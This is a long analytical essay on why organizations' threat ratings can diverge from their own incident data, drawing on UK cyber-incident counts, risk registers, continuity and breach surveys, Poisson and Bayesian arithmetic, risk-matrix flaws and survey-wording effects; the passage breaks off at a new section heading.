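# Why organizations underrate threats that their own incident data show are growing

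## Incident data, threat assessments and when a gap between them is an error

Organizations that run hazardous operations, or that defend themselves against attackers, usually keep a log of incidents and a separate written judgement, in a risk register or a board paper, of how likely or serious each threat is. Logged incidents can multiply while the threat's rating stays the same. Sociologists, psychologists and accident investigators have studied this pattern for decades, most famously in the losses of two NASA space shuttles. It now also concerns companies that build artificial intelligence, which have begun to log misbehaviour by their own systems. Some of these gaps between log and rating are errors, but others disappear once someone checks what the log counts and what the rating covers.

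In British cyber security, both the incident data and the threat assessment are public. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025). The government also publishes a National Risk Register, a list of emergencies the country should plan for. The 2023 edition put the chance of a serious cyber attack on infrastructure at 5–25% over two years and rated its impact "moderate", the middle of five levels. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), published nine months after the NCSC announced its record count, gives the attack the same likelihood and impact ratings. The 2026 edition added cyber attacks on data centres, water companies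 and the police, and gave all three the same scores, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* noted.

The count more than doubled while the rating stayed the same, but that does not necessarily mean anyone made a mistake. The officials who compile the register assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version of an event that is still plausible, and most of the 204 incidents fell well short of that. Each likelihood band also covers risks about five times as likely as those in the band below, so a risk can double without changing band. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the NCSC's count fell to 80 the following year, so an official who had raised the rating because of the 204 incidents would have had equally good reason to lower it again.

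### What the terms cover

An *incident* is an event in which a safeguard, rule or expected limit failed, whether or not serious harm followed. For example, a train running past a red signal is an incident even if the line is empty. A *near miss* is an incident that could have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by chance, as when the train stops a few metres short of another. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur. For trains, this could be the miles they run or the number of red signals they approach. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure.

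A *threat assessment* is an organization's stated judgement of how likely or serious a threat is, expressed as a probability, rating, rank or priority. *Underrating* a threat means assessing it as less likely or serious than the organization's own incident data indicate, after allowing for exposure, detection and severity. This definition excludes organizations that misjudge a threat because they never had the data, since that problem has different causes and remedies.

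Kaplan and Garrick's *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) sets out a standard way to describe risk, as a set of triplets that each give a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. An incident log mostly helps estimate the likelihood of mild scenarios, because those happen often enough to count. A risk register entry may concern a severe scenario that has never happened. Comparing the two therefore requires a premise about what the mild events indicate about the severe one, which people who complain about a gap often leave unstated.

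The likelihood term is ambiguous. Aven (2010) explains that when similar situations repeat, analysts read probability as an unknown long-run frequency that they must estimate. When a situation is unique, they read it as a degree of belief. Analysts can estimate frequencies from incident data, whereas a rating for a national catastrophe is a belief, which the data should influence but cannot determine. Kaplan and Garrick also hold that risk depends partly on what the assessor knows, so two assessors with different information can disagree without either being at fault.

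They can also disagree because they assess different things. *NHSE board places cyber at higher risk and notes potential AI innovation freeze* (HTN, 2026) reports that the board of NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, ranked a cyber incident above a pandemic in its risk registers. The national register ranks a pandemic higher, because it puts both in the same likelihood band but gives a pandemic the top impact score. Neither ranking is evidence against the other. NHS England explained that the national register covers the whole country while its own covers the organization, and that its ranking took account of the preparations already in place.

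### Four reasons why a rising count can mislead

Two rough identities help to keep the possibilities apart:

recorded incidents = exposure × true incident rate × share detected

harm = exposure × true incident rate × share that later defences fail to stop × average loss

A count can rise because any term in the top line rises. Whether the threat has grown depends on the bottom line too.

Exposure is the simplest to check. A firm that doubles its staff should expect about twice as many clicks on fraudulent emails, even if each employee is as careful as before. To separate this effect from real growth in the threat, divide the incident count by a measure of the opportunities for failure over the same period. Headcount is a poor measure if each employee now runs ten automated tools. Even at a constant rate, more exposure means more incidents and, other things equal, more harm. An organization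 that rates the danger per flight or per employee therefore made no error by leaving its rating unchanged, but one that rates the chance of at least one disaster this year should have raised it.

Better detection or reporting can raise an incident count even when the number of actual incidents hasn't changed. Between the years ending in August 2025 and August 2026, the reports the NCSC received rose from 1,727 to 1,831, about 6%. Over the same period, incidents that needed its support fell from 429 to 337, and nationally significant ones fell by 61%. The reports alone would suggest a growing problem, but victims may have become more willing to report. Analysts can test for this by running a new detector over old logs, or by keeping one detection method unchanged for years alongside the improved ones. An easier check is to compare severe incidents with trivial ones. Staff rarely missed severe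 incidents even under the old system, so if only detection has improved, trivial incidents should account for nearly all of the rise.

The third possibility is that severity is falling, which a total incident count can hide. Of the 1,131 incidents in NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*, the agency classed 887 as minor and four as significant. In the next quarter the total rose by about 3%, to 1,164, while direct financial losses rose by 76%, to $5.6 million, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026). In Britain, the NCSC handled one incident fewer in 2024–25 than in the previous year, according to Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*, yet the number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled. Analysts need a count for each severity class, with definitions that stay fixed, and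 preferably a figure for losses as well. The class names are also easily confused. The headline of CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* names the wrong class. Four a week was the rate for nationally significant incidents, and the NCSC classed only 18 incidents in the whole year as "highly significant".

Finally, later defences may now stop the harm. For example, attackers may get past the email filter more often than before, but a newer tool isolates the infected computer before anything spreads. Officials can then justifiably hold a rating steady, and the 2026 guide to the British register states that its changes reflect government efforts to strengthen resilience as well as changes in the risks. But if twice as many attacks reach the last defence, the share that gets through must halve to keep the harm from growing. So the organization needs to know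 how many incidents each layer stopped each year, and it should test the last layer itself instead of waiting for attackers to do it. A short record without failures is weak evidence, because a defence that has stopped all nine attacks it faced could still fail against a quarter of future attacks.

All of these explanations also work in reverse. Staff who tire of filling in forms will report less, and a flat count can then hide a growing threat. Critics who adjust only the rising counts, or only the flat ones, will reach the conclusion they wanted.

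### Comparing two counts

Suppose an organization has accounted for exposure, detection and severity, and its count has risen from 4 incidents in one year to 9 in the next. The count has more than doubled, but the increase may be due to chance.

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. Przyborowski and Wilenski devised a test for comparing two Poisson counts in 1940, and Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004) set it out beside one of their own. The trick is to take the total as given. There were 13 incidents over the two years. If the rate did not change and exposure was equal, each of the 13 was as likely to fall in the second year as in the first, like the toss of a fair coin. The question becomes how often 13 tosses give 9 heads or more:

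(715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 8,192 = 1,093 / 8,192 ≈ 0.13

Under steady conditions, a rise at least this lopsided would happen about one time in eight. If exposure differed between the years, the chance that an incident falls in the second year equals that year's share of total exposure, which is two thirds if exposure doubled.

| Incidents, year 1 and year 2 | Exposure | Change in incident rate | Probability of such a rise if the rate was constant |
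|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | equal | × 2.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 and 9 | doubled in year 2 | × 1.125 | 0.55 |
| 40 and 90 | equal | × 2.25 | 0.000007 |

The top and bottom rows show the same proportional growth. That growth is unmistakable in the bottom row, but in the top row an analyst can't tell whether it is real. In the middle row, the rate barely changed.

The figure of 0.13 is the probability of seeing a rise this large if the threat stayed the same, not the probability that the threat stayed the same. With counts this small, the test has little power. Starting from 4 incidents, the next year's count would have to reach 12 before the probability fell below the conventional threshold of 5%. If the true rate had doubled from 4 a year to 8, the test would detect the change only a little more than one time in five. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's alternative, which does not fix the total in advance,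 is more powerful, though a statistics teaching page, *Poisson Probability*, describes the gain as marginal. No test can make up for a sample of only 13 incidents. When an organization has few incidents, a manager's defence that "we found no significant increase" is therefore weak, as is the accusation that "incidents have more than doubled".

The assumption of independence can also fail. A single flaw in widely used software can let one group of attackers into dozens of companies within a week, producing dozens of logged incidents with one cause. The British series of 89, 204 and 80 varies far more than a constant Poisson rate would produce. Either the true rate jumped and fell back, or incidents arrive in clusters, or officials applied the severity classes differently from year to year. Where incidents cluster, the test overstates the evidence for growth, and counting causes or campaigns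 is better than counting victims.

### How far an estimate should move

A threat assessment needs an estimate of the incident rate, which a significance test does not give. Bayes' theorem provides a rule for combining earlier beliefs with new counts, and Kaplan and Garrick describe its use in risk analysis. For Poisson counts, the arithmetic is short if the analyst expresses the earlier belief as a gamma distribution, a curve over possible incident rates with two settings, called the shape and the rate. (The rate setting is not the incident rate.) The curve's average is the shape divided by the rate setting. To update the curve, the analyst adds the number of new incidents to the shape and the number of new years to the rate setting.

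An analyst who expects about one incident a year might choose a shape of 2 and a rate of 2, which in effect means starting with two imaginary years containing two incidents. After the year with 4 incidents, the estimate is (2 + 4) / (2 + 1) = 2 a year. After the year with 9, which brings the total to 13, it is (2 + 13) / (2 + 2) = 3.75 a year.

The estimate is well under half of the latest count, even though the analyst has done nothing wrong. The calculation assumes that the rate is constant across all the years, which makes the early, quiet years as informative as the recent one. If the threat is growing, that assumption is false and the estimate falls further behind every year. If the third year brought 20 incidents, for example, the estimate would rise only to 7. Some gaps between incident logs and ratings probably arise this way, without anyone ignoring data or feeling pressure to look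 away.

Using only the latest year is worse in a different way, because the analyst will report surges and collapses that are only noise, and colleagues will learn to discount the reports. When 13 incidents fall across two years at a constant rate, the split will be at least as uneven as 9 and 4, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. A compromise is to give older evidence less weight. If the analyst halves the weight of everything known before the second year's count arrives, the estimate is (3 + 9) / (1.5 + 1) = 4.8. How quickly to reduce the weight depends on how fast the threat can change, which the analyst has to judge because 13 incidents are too few to determine it from the log alone.

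Assessors can also draw on evidence other than counts. In November 2026, when the NCSC published the fall from 204 to 80, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His reason was that AI now finds software flaws on a scale that was not possible before, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that use them. Because counts cover only past incidents, an assessor who is judging future threats can have good reason to depart from the count in either direction, provided that the assessor states the reason and others can check it.

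### A test for underrating

An organization underrates a threat when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The assessment and the incidents concern the same threat, over the same organization or population, or else there is a stated and plausible link between the incidents and the more serious event that the assessment covers.
2. The incident rate, after division by exposure, is higher than the assessment implies, by more than chance would explain.
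3. The excess remains after checks for better detection, lower severity and stronger later defences.
4. The assessment lies below the lowest estimate that a competent analyst could defend from the data the organization held at the time, and the organization had no other evidence that would justify the lower figure.

Whether an organization underrates a threat depends on the level of its assessment, not on whether the assessment changed. London Fire Brigade's *Summary of Changes to High and Very High London Risk Register* (2025) reports that the city's 2025 risk register marks a cyber attack on the electricity network as "static", but the rating was already "very high", so keeping it there hardly shows complacency. Conversely, a rating can be too low even if the threat has not grown. Suppose the organization with 4 and then 9 incidents still expects one a year. Growth is unproven, but at a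 true rate of one a year the chance of 13 or more incidents in two years is about two in ten million. Unless detection, severity or defences account for the excess, the organization is underrating the threat, which it would not be doing if it had estimated four a year.

With 40 and 90 incidents, the constant-rate calculation gives 33 a year. But the two-count test has already ruled out a constant rate, so nobody can defend 33 as a forecast. In this case, even a careful analyst whose estimate lags behind the data is making an error.

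Often the records are too thin to show whether a gap is an error, because nobody kept the exposure figures or the severity classes changed. Such cases should be classed as "undetermined", although an organization that watches a count rise for years without collecting the figures needed to interpret it has a different problem. The British register is one such case. It fails the first condition because the NCSC counts incidents at British organizations generally, while the register rates a worst-case attack on infrastructure. A yearly count of severe incidents at infrastructure operators alone, with fixed definitions, would come much closer to settling the question.

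## What surveys show about experienced incidents and perceived threats

The Business Continuity Institute (BCI), a professional body for people who plan how organizations keep working through disruption, has run a survey called the Horizon Scan for more than a decade. It asks each respondent both what happened to their organization last year and what they fear will happen next, which avoids part of the mismatch between the British incident count and the risk register.

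### Safety incidents in the Horizon Scan

BCI's *Complex and Interconnected Risk* (2025) reports that safety incidents ranked first among disruptions in the previous twelve months, ahead of cyberattacks, fraud, security incidents, and IT and telecom outages. The five main concerns for the next twelve months were cyberattacks, extreme weather, IT and telecom outages, data breaches, and the failure of suppliers or critical infrastructure. Safety incidents were not among them. *The Real Threats to Your Business Aren't What You Think* (Epstein, 2025) quotes the full report's description of this as a "disconnect".

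Both lists rank scores that BCI calculates from several answers. The 2022 edition, BCI (2022), includes the questions and the full tables. Respondents gave each of 24 kinds of event a frequency and an impact for the past year, and BCI multiplied the two. For the coming year they gave each event a likelihood and an impact, and BCI multiplied those. The 2025 edition appears to use the same method, since Finextra's *The Human Core of Resilience* gives safety incidents an index of 14.64 and attributes it largely to their frequency. These are some of the 2022 results:

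| Event | Past year: frequency × impact | Rank | Next year: likelihood × impact | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-occupational disease, such as a pandemic | 9.7 × 2.5 | 1 | 3.9 × 2.0 | 1 |
| Safety incident | 7.8 × 1.9 | 6 | 2.4 × 1.6 | 14 |
| Cyberattack and data breach | 6.0 × 2.0 | 9 | 3.1 × 2.2 | 2 |
| Critical infrastructure failure | 3.9 × 2.1 | 21 | 2.4 × 2.0 | 7 |

Respondents had experienced safety incidents more often than cyberattacks, yet they rated cyberattacks more likely to happen in the coming year. Because they were rating likelihood, a natural tendency to worry about what is new can't explain the difference. Cyberattack was also the only one of the 24 events that respondents expected to do more damage per occurrence than it had in the past year.

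Averaging may explain some of the oddity. A factory with fifty minor injuries pulls up the average frequency, but it raises the average likelihood no more than an office that is certain to have one injury. Respondents may also have expected conditions to improve. BCI suggested that safety incidents might fall as staff returned to offices and on-site training resumed, although it thought the new working arrangements gave equal reason to expect more. Most Horizon Scan respondents are continuity planners, who may regard workplace injuries as another department's job.

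Safety incidents are common, and the past-year ranking mostly reflects frequency, because frequency scores run from 3.2 to 11.4 while impact scores run only from 1.8 to 2.5. But in the 2019 edition, which covered 569 organizations, health and safety incidents also caused larger financial losses than cyberattacks or IT outages did, The Auditor reported. If that still holds, continuity planners are leaving out a source of large losses.

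However, the threat they leave out is not growing. The index for safety incidents was 16.1 in the 2021 edition, 14.5 in 2022 and 14.64 in 2025. Finextra's summary ranks safety incidents first in all but one of the past five years, but the 2022 table contradicts this by ranking them sixth. The claim holds only for a broader category of harm to staff that includes disease and stress.

The size of the gap also depends on how experience is measured. When BCI asked in 2025 which single event had caused the most disruption, extreme weather came first with 13.3% of answers, followed by cyberattacks and IT outages with 9.9% each, according to BCI's *Understanding the Threat Landscape* (2025). These are also the top three concerns for the coming year, so there is hardly a gap on this measure. Even on the index, the mismatch is smaller than the top-ranked events alone suggest. Across all 24 events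 in the 2022 tables, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. BCI's questionnaire for the 2026 edition again covers both past incidents and future concerns, so readers will be able to check whether safety incidents drop out again.

### Less attention to a steady threat

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government survey, uses a more representative sample. Ipsos surveyed businesses and charities between August and December 2025 for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office. In the previous twelve months, 43% of businesses and 28% of charities had identified a breach or attack, similar to the year before. Some 72% of businesses said that cyber security was a high priority for senior management, also little changed. Among charities, that share fell from 68% to 60%, mainly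 because it declined among those with low incomes.

Charities paid less attention to a threat that the survey found was about as common as before. That may be unwise, but it does not show that they were underrating a growing threat. If anything, the attacks became milder. The share of charities that experienced impersonation fell from 11% to 7%, and the share that had an account or system taken over fell from 3% to 1%. Of the charities that identified any attack, 57% had experienced only phishing (fraudulent messages that try to trick staff), up from 46%. The median charity put the cost of its most disruptive attack at £0, and the 95th percentile was only £1,000. On that evidence, a small charity with a funding crisis could reasonably have given cyber security a lower priority. However, ransomware crimes, in which attackers lock up data and demand payment, rose from under 0.5% of charities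 to 1%.

A flat prevalence doesn't prove that the threat was flat, either. Prevalence is the share of organizations hit at least once, so a charity that received one fraudulent email counts the same as one that received five hundred. Among charities that were victims of cyber crime, the median number of crimes was three and the mean was 19, so a few victims suffered far more than the rest. Attacks on those few could multiply without changing the 28%, and some interviewees believed that phishing was increasing.

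Organizations can report only the breaches they notice. The share of charities that trained staff in cyber security fell from 21% to 17% in the same year. If organizations detect fewer breaches when they pay less attention to security, the fall in attention could itself have kept the reported prevalence from rising.

The national totals also don't show which charities lowered the priority they gave to cyber security. If the 28% that had identified attacks kept it a high priority and only the others lowered it, then no charity disregarded its own incident data. To check this, an analyst would have to compare how priority changed in charities with and without a recent breach, ideally by surveying the same charities two years in a row.

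### Insider threats

An insider threat is the risk of harm from an organization's own staff or accounts, whether through malice, carelessness or a stolen password. Much of the survey evidence on it comes from consultants and software companies that also sell protection against it. For one such report, *Insider risk* (2026), PwC's UK risk and forensics practice surveyed senior leaders in risk, legal, finance and technology roles between December 2025 and February 2026. A third reported an insider incident in the past twelve months, and 27% said that their executive team saw insider risk as a critical priority. PwC presents these results as a sign that organizations are aware of the risk but do not treat it as urgent.

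But 60% of the same respondents called insider risk an important or critical issue for their board. These percentages measure different things, so comparing the 33% with either the 27% or the 60% doesn't show whether organizations care too little about the threat or more than their experience warrants. An organization that has had no incident may still have good reason to treat the threat as critical.

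The sample also seems to have been tiny. PwC doesn't give the number of respondents, but most of its percentages match whole numbers of people out of 15 (33% is 5, 27% is 4 and 60% is 9). If there were 15 respondents, 5 reports of an incident would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 62%, and the difference between 33% and 27% would be one person. Because PwC reports only one round of answers, the survey can't show whether insider incidents are becoming more frequent.

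PwC argues that organizations file incidents by outcome, so a fraud that an employee helped commit is logged as fraud, and an employee's misuse of a password is logged as a cyber incident. When investigators look closely at a serious case, they often find that an insider was involved. If PwC is right, many organizations have no usable count of insider incidents. They may well misjudge the threat, but this would not count as underrating because they lack the data. The 13% who were unsure whether they had experienced an insider incident, or preferred not to say, are weak evidence for this view.

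### When concern rises with incidents, or without them

Organizations can also become alarmed quickly. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) regularly asks businesses what they expect to disrupt their supply chains over the coming year. In the survey of 16–29 November 2026, which drew 9,739 responses, 29% of businesses with at least ten employees named cyberattacks. Business Quarter's *Cybersecurity concerns threaten business supply chains* (2026) reports that the figure had been 20% in October and 13% the previous December. The ONS said recent events may have contributed, including an outage of Microsoft 365, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and attacks on the refrigeration systems of European supermarkets.

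Concern among British businesses thus more than doubled around the time that the NCSC's yearly count of nationally significant incidents fell by more than half. The increase may have been reasonable rather than an overreaction to a few vivid events. The NCSC's year ended in August, before the events of the autumn, and its chief executive was also warning of worse to come. A British count would also miss outages at foreign suppliers that harm British businesses. Still, only one of the three kinds of event that the ONS listed was a cyberattack, so ordinary service failures may have made some businesses more afraid of attackers.

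News seems to have had a similar effect a year earlier. DSIT's interviewees said that high-profile attacks in the media had made cyber risk a higher priority for their organizations. Meanwhile, the share of businesses that had experienced ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. In BCI's 2022 interviews, a resilience manager at a British utility said the board asked after every cyber event on the news whether the company could be next.

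This is not necessarily irrational, because one company's record is a small sample and its board can learn a good deal from attacks on a hundred similar companies. A board overrates a threat when its concern goes beyond what the wider record supports, for example if it ranks a famous type of attack first even though its own systems are not vulnerable to it. These surveys do not contain the information needed to identify such a board. They show that concern can rise while at least some incident counts fall, which suggests overrating but does not establish it.

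In the Horizon Scan surveys, concern about pandemics rose and then fell over several years. In the survey that closed at the end of December 2019, respondents ranked non-occupational disease second from last among their concerns for 2020. BCI (2021) then reported a score of 18.6 for it, the highest in the history of the series. In the survey for 2022, respondents still ranked it first, although they scored its impact over the past year at 2.5 out of 4, down from 3.2. In the 2025 edition, only 3.4% named a pandemic among their main concerns for the next five to ten years, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). That figure covers a longer period ahead than the others, so it is not directly comparable, but it fits BCI's complaint in 2022 that practitioners keep worrying about whatever they were most exposed to the year before.

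Organizations had no incident data of their own that pointed to a pandemic, so their misjudgement for 2020 does not count as underrating in the sense used here. The 3.4% is harder to excuse, because most of these organizations now have detailed records of what a pandemic did to them, and several quiet years have not eliminated the chance of another.

Concern about artificial intelligence has risen faster still. The insurer Allianz asked 3,338 risk specialists in 97 countries and territories for their main business concerns for 2026, and AI came second, up from tenth a year earlier. Allianz did not compare this ranking with a count of AI incidents, so the jump could be a late response to a growing threat or an overreaction.

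Concern and experience sometimes match. The security company Bitdefender surveyed over 1,200 IT and security professionals in six countries for its 2026 report. SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports that cloud services were a leading concern for 44% of them, and 41.8% had experienced a breach of cloud services in the past year. Their views on AI matched their experience less closely. The AI-driven threat they named most often was malware that rewrites itself to escape detection (55.9%), but 59.2% had confirmed attackers using AI to deceive people. Bitdefender sells software that detects malware, and it chose which threats to ask about.

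### Concern, preparation and confidence

Organizations can have a gap between the incidents they have experienced and the threats they fear, between the threats they fear and those they have prepared for, or between how ready they feel and how they perform when tested. Only the first gap bears directly on whether they underrate a threat. Each gap needs different evidence and a different remedy, but reports on these surveys often describe any shortfall as a failure to take a threat seriously.

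Organizations do not always prepare well for the threats that worry them. *Businesses fear cyberattacks more than anything else* (Geller, 2026) reports on a survey by the insurer Travelers in which cyberattacks were businesses' greatest fear, although many companies were not preparing thoroughly for one. These companies do not underrate the threat. They may lack money or staff, or they may hope that their insurer will pay. *What lies ahead for the resilience industry in 2025 and beyond?* (BCI, 2024) reports a similar gap for extreme weather, which ranked second among concerns for the following year, although few organizations regularly practised for it. In the ONS survey, 42% of businesses with fewer than ten employees had no measures against the failure of their digital systems, compared with 4% of those with at least 250. Resources probably explain much of that difference.

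Such gaps can close quickly. The World Economic Forum found that the share of organizations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. An organization can also be well prepared for an event it ranks low. Some continuity planners now write what BCI calls "agnostic" plans, which deal with the loss of staff, buildings or systems whatever the cause. A mistaken ranking does less damage to these planners, because the plan they would use in a flood will also partly work in a pandemic.

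Surveys rarely include the tests needed to show that organizations are overconfident. PwC found that 27% of its respondents were very confident and 60% somewhat confident in their measures against insider risk, while only 40% had carried out a full reassessment in the past year. It suggested that confidence "may be overstated". That could be true, but the survey contains no exercise, audit or simulated theft that would show how well the measures work. BCI's figures on supply chains are slightly stronger evidence. About 80% of companies reported continuity arrangements in their supply chain, but only around half sought any verification, such as evidence that suppliers had practised. The pandemic provided an unplanned test, and BCI reported that organizations had to rewrite their plans from scratch.

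Confidence has fallen among small organizations. *How companies can quantify cyber resilience* (World Economic Forum, 2026) notes that 35% of those in the Forum's 2025 survey considered their resilience to cyberattacks inadequate, seven times the share in 2022. Employees of a company that sells data recovery wrote the article, so they had an interest in the finding, but the figure is evidence against the idea that organizations are generally complacent.

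### How strong the evidence is

These surveys are weak evidence that organizations in general underrate threats that their own data show are growing. None follows the same organizations over several years, divides their incidents by exposure, and compares the result with a stated probability. The Horizon Scan comes closest, because the same respondents rate both the past frequency and the future likelihood of each event. Its results on safety incidents are puzzling, but that threat has stayed roughly level. The breaches survey has the best sample, but it found no growth in the threat. PwC's survey is too small to be conclusive.

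The surveys better support a more modest claim, that concern follows incident data only loosely. Organizations seem to worry less about routine harms such as workplace injuries than their frequency would suggest, and more about cyberattacks. BCI's explanation is that safety problems lack the "feeling of imminent threat" that comes with attacks and natural disasters. If so, organizations should be most likely to underrate threats that cause frequent, familiar and mostly mild incidents, and should sometimes overrate threats that are in the news. The surveys are consistent with this, but they can't rule out the possibility that respondents weigh severity properly and the published indices don't properly account for it.

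Security companies also have more reason to publicize a survey that finds a gap between risk and readiness than one that finds their customers' fears match their experience. The number of reports that announce a gap is therefore weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

A useful survey would ask each organization how many incidents of a given kind it recorded in each of the last three years, how much activity produced them, and how likely it thinks at least one serious incident is next year. Researchers would then compare the answers within each organization and check a year later what happened.

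## How survey wording and rating scales create or hide a gap

Risk registers and survey reports record a manager's opinion of a threat as a rank, a rating or a ticked box. Converting an opinion into one of these forms can hide a real change or suggest one that didn't happen.

### Ranks

Suppose a company puts the chance of a serious fraud by an employee at 10% a year and the chance of a ransomware attack at 8%. A year later it puts them at 20% and 40%. Its estimate for fraud has doubled, but fraud has dropped from first place to second. Someone who sees only the two rankings will think the company worries less about fraud than it did. If the company has also logged more fraud, that reader will conclude that it is underrating the threat, even though its estimate has doubled. A threat can also rise in the ranking while its estimate falls, if the estimate for a threat above it falls even lower.

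Ranks also hide the size of a change. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents chose the top risk for the year. Extreme weather fell only from second place to third, although its share of the choices dropped from 14% to 8%. Lower down, very few respondents separate one place from the next. Adverse outcomes of AI came eighth with 4% and cyber insecurity ninth with 3%.

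Publishing the scores behind a ranking helps show whether a risk fell because respondents rated it lower or only because they rated other risks higher. Most environmental risks fell in the World Economic Forum's two-year ranking, and the Forum reports that their severity scores fell too, so respondents had rated them as less severe.

### Rating bands and risk matrices

Many risk registers sort likelihoods into bands, and one band might run from 10% to 50%. A threat that rises from 12% to 45% keeps its rating, although it has become nearly four times as likely. A threat that rises from 9% to 11% moves up a band. If incidents quadruple while the rating stays the same, an auditor can't tell whether managers missed the rise or recorded it correctly in a band too wide to show it.

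A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood band and an impact band into one overall rating, often coloured green, amber or red. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published the best-known critique of these grids, arguing that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps under 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Three invented threats show why, on a grid where a "medium" likelihood is 10–50% a year and a "medium" loss is £100,000 to £1 million.

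| Threat | Yearly likelihood | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Bands (likelihood, loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | £110,000 | £13,200 | medium, medium |
| B | 45% | £950,000 | £427,500 | medium, medium |
| C | 9% | £950,000 | £85,500 | low, medium |

The matrix gives A and B the same rating, although B's expected loss is 32 times as large. It also ranks A above C, whose expected loss is more than six times A's. Caution can't justify this order, because a board that especially fears large losses would have even more reason to put C first. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a US military standard reverses the order of two fuel-leak hazards in the same way.

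The errors are worst when frequent events are mild and rare ones severe. Suppose likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and the matrix splits both scales at 0.5. A threat with a likelihood of 0.35 and an impact of 0.40 is in the lower half of both scales, so it is rated "low". Its risk, likelihood times impact, is 0.14. A threat with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.10 is rated "medium", but its risk is only 0.065. Every "low" threat in this example has a risk above 0.125 and every "medium" one has a risk below it, so the matrix puts every such pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get about half right. Cox called this "worse than useless". According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), such mixtures of threats are quite common. An incident log with many trivial events and a few grave ones will often show this pattern.

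Better design helps somewhat. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* describes two online experiments with 2,699 participants. A matrix did not always inform people better than plain text, but they understood it better when its axis labels grew geometrically, as the underlying bands did. Clearer labels don't make the bands narrower, so a register meant to reveal change also needs to print the estimate itself. The BCI's indices have a related weakness because multiplying impact scores treats a 4 as twice the damage of a 2.

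### Time horizons

A threat with a steady 10% chance of striking each year has a 19% chance of striking within two years and a 65% chance within ten, if the years are independent. Three managers who gave these figures, each for a different period, would be describing the same risk. Britain's National Risk Register gives likelihoods over two years, so its 5–25% band for a serious cyber attack on infrastructure corresponds to roughly 2.5–13% a year. A company needs to make this conversion before comparing its own yearly estimate with the register's.

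The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked adverse outcomes of AI eighth for 2026, thirtieth over two years and fifth over ten. The two-year period includes 2026, so the passage of time can hardly explain the drop from eighth to thirtieth. The question format probably explains much of it. The 2026 ranking counts first choices, and 4% of respondents were enough to put AI eighth, while the two-year ranking uses average severity scores. A few very worried people can raise a threat's rank in a count of first choices but barely change an average. The Forum suggests instead that respondents see AI's harms as still distant or as part of other risks on the list, such as misinformation.

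### Lists, scales and the word "concern"

If respondents count AI's harms under other headings, the way a survey divides its list of threats affects the ranking. Suppose 30% of managers would name cyberattacks as their greatest fear. If the questionnaire lists ransomware, data theft and denial of service separately, each might get 10%, and all three would rank below a fear that 12% of managers share.

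A prompted question offers a list of answers, while an unprompted one lets respondents answer in their own words. In an experiment Schuman and Presser published in 1981, 61.5% of people picked "to think for themselves" from a list as the most important thing to prepare children for life. Without a list, only 4.6% gave such an answer. A list can therefore make managers look alert to a threat they would never have mentioned. When there is no list, they may seem unaware of a threat because they take it for granted, and they will tend to name whatever is in the news, as many of DSIT's interviewees did. The breaches survey uses both kinds of question, so readers need to check which kind produced a figure before comparing it with another.

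Answer options can influence how people report past events. Psychologists who asked people how much television they watched each day got lower figures when the options started at half an hour than when they started at two and a half hours. Respondents seem to have read the options as a hint about what was normal. A form whose options for yearly incidents stop at "more than 5" will probably produce lower counts than one whose options go up to "more than 500".

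Even the numbers printed on a rating scale can change people's answers. In an experiment reported in *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991), 1,032 German adults rated their success in life on eleven points from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". A randomly chosen half saw the points numbered from 0 to 10, and the rest saw them numbered from −5 to +5. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% placed themselves at the midpoint or below, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 scale. Respondents apparently took 0 to mean an absence of success and −5 to mean outright failure. Reluctance to give oneself a negative score could also play a part, but the effect was just as strong in a follow-up where students rated their parents.

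The numbers on a rating scale also affect how readers interpret a rating. Schwarz and colleagues told 22 students how a man had rated his satisfaction with his health and asked them to guess how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. The students guessed 2.2 visits on average if he had chosen −4 on a scale from −5 to +5, and 1.0 if he had chosen the equivalent point, 1, on a scale from 0 to 10. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few students, but an organization that redesigns its risk form should expect both the ratings and the board's reaction to them to shift.

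Many surveys ask how concerned respondents are about an event, which differs from how likely they think it is. An office manager may be almost certain that someone will lose a laptop this year but feel little concern because the disks are encrypted. A plant manager may put the chance of an explosion at one in a thousand and worry about it daily. If laptop losses double and the office manager's concern stays low, that doesn't show that the manager's estimate of their likelihood is wrong.

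### Who answers, and about whom

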